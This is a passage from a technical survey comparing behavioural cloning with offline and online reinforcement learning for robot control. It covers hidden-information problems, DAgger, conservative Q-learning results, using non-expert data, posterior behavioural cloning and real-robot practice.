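If the clone can't be given a fact, the engineer can withhold it from the demonstrator too. Operators can view the scene only through the robot's camera, and a solver can plan over possible scenarios instead of reading the actual future. A demonstrator who doesn't know where the tiger is has to listen, so the recordings will include listening. The demonstrator must still be able to do the task with less information. A person may be slower, and a solver may need much more computing time, as in the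 clinic.

*Labelling the learner's own histories*, as DAgger does, corrects the misuse of past actions. In the lever game, the learner pulls a lever without knowing whether it is good, and the demonstrator then names the action it would take. Across many histories, the learner's pulls are unrelated to the good lever's position but their results are informative, so training on these labels teaches the learner to rely on results. In three simulated control tasks, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues found that DAgger quickly approached the performance of a clone that received the hidden facts.

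This remedy works only if the demonstrator can answer questions during training and the hidden fact becomes apparent during the episode. DAgger can teach a player how to use a report about the tiger, but not to ask for one.

If no demonstrator is available, the learner can try to *infer the hidden fact* from how the environment responds. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. The learner explores the environment, and a network learns to estimate a hidden variable that helps to predict the next state. The exploring policy doesn't know the hidden fact, so its actions contain no clue to it.
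2. The network estimates the hidden variable for each recorded demonstration, and the clone learns the demonstrator's action from the state and this estimate.
3. In use, the network updates its estimate after every step, and the clone acts on the latest one.

The control tasks included a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. The method clearly beat plain cloning on all three tasks, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. It requires access to the environment and a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the episode, such as a forecast for the whole trip. It therefore doesn't cover separate patches of ice along the road.

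The researchers also prove that the correct policy can be found from recordings alone, without exploration. They assume infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, each of which visits every state-action pair infinitely often. This is the strongest form of coverage, and optimal demonstrations generally can't provide it. The learner needs it to recognise which hidden fact would explain any given sequence of events.

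Sometimes it is enough for the clone to notice that it lacks information. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of demonstrations recorded under the same hidden conditions. The model predicts one demonstration without help, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If seeing the first makes the second easier to predict, the model was missing something. For a possible action sequence y, the measure of confidence is

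C = p(y) / p(y | the other demonstration was also y).

In the tiger task, the model gives the left door a probability of ½. Given that another demonstrator opened that door in the same episode, the probability rises to 1, so C = ½. If two operators choose at random between equally good routes, knowing one choice doesn't help to predict the other, so C = 1. C can therefore distinguish harmless variety from privileged information, which look identical in ordinary recordings. For a well-calibrated model, the probability of doing something the demonstrator would never have done is at most 1 − C on average.

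Johnson and colleagues tested this on a grid with a frozen lake, where part of the ice was unsafe. The demonstrators always knew which part, but the model could see it only half the time. A plain clone would have crossed at random places. Under the rule that C must be within 0.05 of 1, the model crossed the lake when it could see the unsafe ice and walked around the lake otherwise. The method requires two independent demonstrations for each hidden condition, and the demonstrators must sometimes take the safe route. In the tiger task, neither door would pass the test, and the model would have no alternative action.

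A learner that has no demonstrations of listening needs another source of information to learn to do it. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues first infer from the demonstrations which rewards the demonstrator was probably pursuing. The engineer then estimates the penalty for undemonstrated actions such as listening. Finally, a program searches for the policy with the best average return in a simulator that draws the hidden fact at random. In the tiger task, the engineer's estimate can be rough because, if listening always reveals the tiger, listening once before choosing a door is better than opening one at random as long as the penalty is below 55 points.

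## When rewards or reinforcement learning do better than cloning

When an assumption fails, an engineer can repair the data and clone again, or use reinforcement learning instead. Offline reinforcement learning needs a reward for each recorded decision but no further interaction with the environment. In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts in the environment and changes its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. Online training often starts from a cloned policy, because a random policy may never receive a reward.

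### Choosing among recorded actions

Most offline methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s if the policy chooses well from then on. For every recorded step with reward r and next state s′, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Repeated passes over the data carry information about later rewards back to earlier decisions.

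This lets a learner combine the good parts of different recordings. Suppose two operators drive to the charger through the same doorway. One takes three moves to reach the doorway and nine more to reach the charger, while the other takes eight and then four. Both score −12, so success filtering can't separate them, and a clone that follows each operator half the time also averages −12. Offline reinforcement learning values the doorway at −4, so taking the three-move route to it scores −7 in total.

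Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, build such combinations into the data. For each recorded step, their program looks for a more valuable next state in another recording. If that state is at least as likely as the original one under a learned model of the environment, the program generates an action to connect them. An ordinary clone trained on the improved recordings could compete with the best offline methods of the time on simulated control tasks.

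Q-values also help separate skill from luck, because they average over the recorded results of an action. In the gambling task, the small gamble has a value of −2.5, even though it paid 1 in half of the recorded cases.

For actions missing from the data, Q is an extrapolation, and taking the maximum tends to select extrapolations that are too high. If four actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate is about 2 points too high on average. The update then passes this error on to earlier states. A learner that can practise would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't. *Conservative* methods therefore lower the values of actions with few or no records, and *policy-constraint* methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

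For a conservative method, Kumar and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

√(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N.

Every term in this bound shrinks as the number of records N grows, which is not true of the bound for cloning. With 100 states, a horizon of 100, two million records and C* = 2, this formula bounds the loss at 0.11, where the achievable return is 1. The cloning formula gives 50, which guarantees nothing. With perfect expert data (C* = 1), cloning has the smaller bound, at 0.005 compared with 0.076 for the offline method. Kumar and colleagues show that no offline method can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case with such data. The loss then comes entirely from missing states, and recorded rewards contain no information about those.

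### Critical states

Real expert data are seldom that perfect, and Kumar and colleagues look for tasks in which rewards help even with near-expert demonstrations. In their analysis, whether rewards help depends on how many states are *critical*. A state is not critical if it has a large set of actions whose values are within ε/H of the best action's value, while all other actions are clearly worse. A policy that picks from that large set at each of H steps loses at most ε in total.

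A robot crossing a wide hall can take most directions until it reaches a narrow doorway, where only one will work. An arm can approach a cup along many paths but must close its gripper correctly at the end. On a path along a cliff, every state is critical because a wrong step anywhere can lead to a fall.

Suppose that in the hall three of the four directions are fine, and the operator takes the fourth by mistake 5% of the time. A clone will make the same mistake equally often. Offline reinforcement learning only has to learn that the fourth direction is worse, not which of the others is best. In the doorway, both methods have to learn the one correct action. Kumar and colleagues prove that a policy-constraint method does at least as well as cloning if an episode contains about one critical state on average. They also assume that states appear in the data as often as the optimal policy visits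 them, and that the data include every state-action pair a minimum number of times.

Tests of the theory used three ten-by-ten grids with a reward only for success. One grid had a single critical state, another had several, and the third was a cliff walk. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the robot started from the same places as in the recordings. When the starting places differed, offline reinforcement learning did much better, even though the demonstrator still acted optimally in every state. Its lead also grew with the share of data from a random policy.

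### Noisy data against expert data

The most striking results in the 2022 study come from multi-stage tasks in which a simulated robot arm received camera images. Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data. The noisy datasets came from scripted controllers with random errors and included failed attempts, and each was as large as the corresponding expert dataset.

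| Task | Clone, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Changing the algorithm alone raised success by 9 to 32 percentage points after tuning. Replacing the expert data with noisy data then added 41 to 62 points. The mistakes in the noisy data exposed the learner to more states, and it could learn from the rewards which actions to avoid there. A plain clone would have copied the mistakes. The experiment does not show how well cloning would have done with noise injection.

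On noisy data, the gap between the clone and CQL was 59 points in the first task, which has a horizon (H) of 40, and 71 points in the last, which has a horizon of 80. A wider gap at the longer horizon is consistent with the theory. If the noisy data give enough weight to the states that the optimal policy often visits, the offline method's bound grows with the square root of H rather than with H.

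### Where cloning kept its lead

On recordings of people opening a door with a simulated hand, the clone scored 86.3% and tuned CQL 79.1%. In a large maze, the clone scored 4.8% and CQL scored zero. Neither method succeeded at moving an object to a target position. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the margins of error for the door results overlap.

Across the eleven expert datasets in the study, untuned CQL beat the clone once, lost nine times and tied once. After tuning that used no test episodes, it won eight times, lost twice and tied once. When the learned values became extremely negative, the researchers took this as a sign of overfitting and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. When the values were stable, they used a technique that lets the network represent more detail. The clone had an advantage because its scores came from the checkpoint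 that did best in test episodes.

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*. They trained single policies to control 16 simulated walking robots, using either cloning or implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data. On expert data for walking forwards, cloning and IQL earned almost the same reward (63.3 and 63.4). On data sampled from the whole course of an expert's training, IQL earned more than cloning both forwards (54.6 to 49.7) and backwards (51.9 to 42.9). When 70% of the data came from early, clumsy training, IQL earned more forwards (36.6 to 30.5), but cloning earned more backwards (41.4 to 38.7).

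Pooling such poor data from many robots can sharply lower performance. With the mostly clumsy forward data, IQL scored 78.9 on one two-legged robot when trained on that robot alone, but 0.9 when trained on all 16 together. But pooling raised a four-legged robot's score from 13.8 to 52.4, probably because the pool contained many similar robots. Abe and colleagues found that data from different robots pulled the shared network in conflicting directions, and that updating it for one group of similar robots at a time reduced the conflict.

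### Play and failed attempts as extra data

Recorded play and failed attempts usually have no rewards attached. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) gives every step of an expert demonstration a reward of 1 and every other recorded step a reward of 0. The learner then places a higher value on states outside the demonstrations if it can get back to the demonstrations quickly from them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has about 90% of the value of the demonstrated state it leads to, and one a hundred steps away has about 37%.

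Standard offline methods often failed to exploit this. In a continuous space, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so there is no shared point at which to switch from one to the other. One method, IDQL, trains a clone on all the data, lets it propose several actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Huang and colleagues found that the value estimates were reasonably accurate near the data, but the clone proposed too narrow a range of actions to include the best one.

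Their method, RISE, widens the proposals by penalising policies that change sharply between similar states and by copying recorded actions to nearby states as additional training examples. The table compares success rates, in per cent, when expert demonstrations cover only a small range of starting positions or are otherwise scarce. The selection method, from Yue and colleagues, adds only the stretches of non-expert data that lead to expert states.

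| Task and extra data | Clone, expert data only | Clone, all data | Clone with selection | IDQL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square peg, play (simulated) | 18.7 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 19.6 | 50.7 |
| Square peg, poor attempts (simulated) | 8.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Threading, play (simulated) | 17.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Lampshade, play (real) | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
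| Furniture leg, poor attempts (real) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Cloning all the data usually failed on simulated play data, where most actions have nothing to do with the task. Selecting which data to clone recovered much of the benefit on some tasks without any value estimates, so it is a sensible step before offline reinforcement learning. RISE gained little on threading, a task that requires precision. Huang and colleagues warn that smoothing sacrifices precision and that an engineer has to know where the task can tolerate the loss. Sometimes the expert and non-expert data remain too far apart to connect.

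The extra data can also come from the policy's own test episodes. Adding successful episodes to the expert set and failed ones to the non-expert set raised the success rate on the lampshade task from 20% to 55% after one round and to 60% after two.

### Deciding what to do with a fixed dataset

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If an elaborate offline method can't beat the clone, the data may contain too little information to do better, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

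An engineer can check several conditions before trying a method that learns from rewards. The recordings must include different actions in similar states, since the learner can't use rewards to choose an action that nobody tried. The rewards must reflect the real objective. The learner must also observe whatever made the recorded actions good, which it doesn't in the tiger task.

Large logs of mixed quality often have the variety that offline reinforcement learning needs, but curated robot demonstrations often lack it. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as less suited to robot datasets for which successful demonstrations are easy to collect. If a policy cloned from such demonstrations fails because it drifts into unfamiliar states, it is usually simpler to record recoveries and clone again. If the demonstrations are good but too slow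 or imprecise for the job, practising the task with reinforcement learning can improve the policy more than offline reinforcement learning or added recoveries.

### Actions that a clone has ruled out

Online reinforcement learning can improve a clone only through the actions the clone tries. Suppose that only one action in some state leads to success, and the demonstrator takes it 1% of the time. With 50 recordings of that state, there is a 61% chance that the action appears in none of them. In that case, a lookup-table clone gives the action a probability of zero. The immediate loss is small, since the demonstrator succeeded only 1% of the time. But reinforcement learning that starts from this clone never tries the action, so its success rate stays at zero. If it started from the demonstrator's policy, it would find the action within a few hundred attempts and could raise the success rate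 to 100%.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* turns this into a requirement called *demonstrator action coverage*. A policy π meets it with factor κ if, in every state and for every action,

π(a | s) ≥ κ · π_dem(a | s).

A policy with κ = 0.1 needs up to ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action. This requirement applies to every action, whereas Chen and colleagues' coverage profile is an average.

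The paper proves that standard cloning can fail this requirement so badly that the expected shortfall from the best policy stays at 0.5 or more after any number of practice episodes. The proof uses two tasks that the clone cannot tell apart by practising. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million is no better for a robot that can practise only a few hundred times.

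Adding random actions in every state hurts the clone's performance and rarely tries any particular missing action. If an engineer can accept 1% random actions and there are 30 actions to choose from, the probability of trying a particular missing action is 1 in 3,000 at each decision. More demonstrations make this trade-off worse, because the clone becomes more accurate and a random action is then a larger step down from the action it would have chosen.

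### Modelling uncertainty about the demonstrator

Posterior behavioural cloning concentrates the variation in states where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. If all policies are equally plausible before the researchers see any data, the *posterior*, their updated estimate of the demonstrator's policy, gives an action the probability

(n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A),

where n(s, a) counts the recordings of action a in state s, n(s) counts all recordings of that state, and A is the number of actions.

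If a cell on the grid has two recordings, both north, a standard clone always goes north there, while the posterior gives north a probability of 3/6 and each of the other three moves 1/6. With 200 recordings, all north, each other move gets 1/204. The method mixes the posterior with the standard clone. For a horizon of eight, as on the grid, the posterior gets a weight of one eighth, so each untried move has a probability of about 2% in the cell with two recordings and 0.06% in the cell with 200.

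The extra variation lowers the return only slightly, because a clone with two recordings of a state may well be wrong about it anyway. The paper proves that the mixture has the same bound on lost return as a standard clone, up to a constant factor. It also proves that the mixture achieves a κ of roughly 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms, for actions that the demonstrator takes with a probability of up to about 1/A. No method with the same bound can achieve a κ much better than 1/A.

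For robots with continuous actions, the researchers approximate the posterior in three steps:

1. They train an ensemble of simple networks, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. In each state, they measure how much the networks' predicted actions disagree.
3. They add random noise of that size to the recorded actions and train a diffusion policy on the result.

All of this is supervised learning. To test it, the researchers let each policy practise for 2,000 episodes and trained a value function on the results. The policy then proposed several actions in each state, and the robot carried out the one with the highest value. The table gives success rates in per cent and also includes, for comparison, a clone trained with equal noise in all states.

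| Tasks | Standard clone before practice | Posterior clone before practice | Standard clone after practice | Equal-noise clone after practice | Posterior clone after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Libero tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Lift (robomimic) | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Can (robomimic) | 43.1 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Square (robomimic) | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

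The two kinds of clone performed about equally before practice, so testing them then would not have shown which was the better starting point. After practice, the posterior clone's advantage was large on Libero and slight on Square. Two other reinforcement-learning methods also improved faster when they started from the posterior clone, needing about half as much practice on some robomimic tasks.

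A further test on Lift suggests that the posterior clone's advantage comes mostly from offering better actions to choose from at deployment, not from more informative practice. Success was 82.7% when the standard clone practised and the posterior clone proposed actions at deployment, and 29.4% with the roles reversed. The theory emphasises actions never tried during practice, but here a value function trained on the standard clone's practice could still select better actions when the posterior clone proposed them.

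On a real robot arm, the researchers trained both clones on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob into a pot, then on 100 practice episodes. With practice, the standard clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. On a related task, picking up a banana, the standard clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. With so few trials, the size of the difference is uncertain.

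Demonstrator action coverage also requires a policy to cover only the actions the demonstrator might take. In the tiger task, the demonstrator never listens, so a policy can meet the requirement perfectly without ever listening. After 1,000 recordings, the posterior probability of listening is only 1 in 1,003. If the best action is one a privileged demonstrator would never need, the engineer has to make the learner try it.

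### Practising on a robot

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, took a large cloned robot policy, π0.6, through a short period of real practice on four precise tasks. The robot had to drive a small screw, fasten a zip tie, and plug in a charger and an Ethernet cable. For each task, they first fine-tuned the clone on one to ten hours of demonstrations and then froze it. A small new network received a compressed summary of the clone's internal state, together with the chunk of actions ã that the clone proposed, and learned to output a better chunk a. Its training minimised

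−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where x is the network's view of the situation. The Q term rewards chunks that lead to success, and the other term keeps them close to the clone's proposal. Setting β to zero caused the largest drop in performance of any change the researchers tried, so cloning still contributed a great deal after the practice had begun.

Reinforcement learning was applied only to the 5 to 20 seconds of each task that needed the most precision. In tests of that phase, the success rate for driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot worked up to three times as fast across the tasks. Practice took 400 to 1,000 episodes, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data.

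These phases resemble Kumar and colleagues' critical states, but in their offline theory reinforcement learning gains its advantage in the non-critical states and does only as well as cloning in the critical ones. Practice can also produce actions that no demonstration contains. The cloned policy often approached the Ethernet port, backed off and tried again, whereas the one trained through practice pressed and wiggled the connector. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. DAgger reached a similar success rate on this task but could not exceed the speed of the people it copied.

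Amin and colleagues likewise argue that corrections help robots fix large mistakes but do little to make them faster. They trained robots with both practice and corrections, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

Other recent papers also report higher success rates after reinforcement learning. *Z-1* (2026) covers 24 simulated household tasks, and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) covers four tasks on a real robot, using a learned model of the world to provide feedback. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites and closely reproduces results from RL4VLA, a 2025 study that tested policies in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

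| System and test | After cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *Z-1* | 67.4% | 80.6% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| RL4VLA, familiar conditions | about 78% | about 94% |
| RL4VLA, unfamiliar conditions | about 55% | about 75% |

The trained policies had experience that the clones lacked, so these figures do not show how well the clones would have done if the same effort had gone into collecting more demonstrations. Practice also needs supervision. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a person judged every attempt, sometimes took over, and decided when to hand control to the new network.

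More imitation can work better than reinforcement learning when a strong demonstrator can label the states the learner reaches. In Li and colleagues' tests on software repair, small language models learned more from a larger model's answers at every turn than from reinforcement learning. A teacher's answer corrects a particular decision, while a test result at the end only scores the attempt as a whole.
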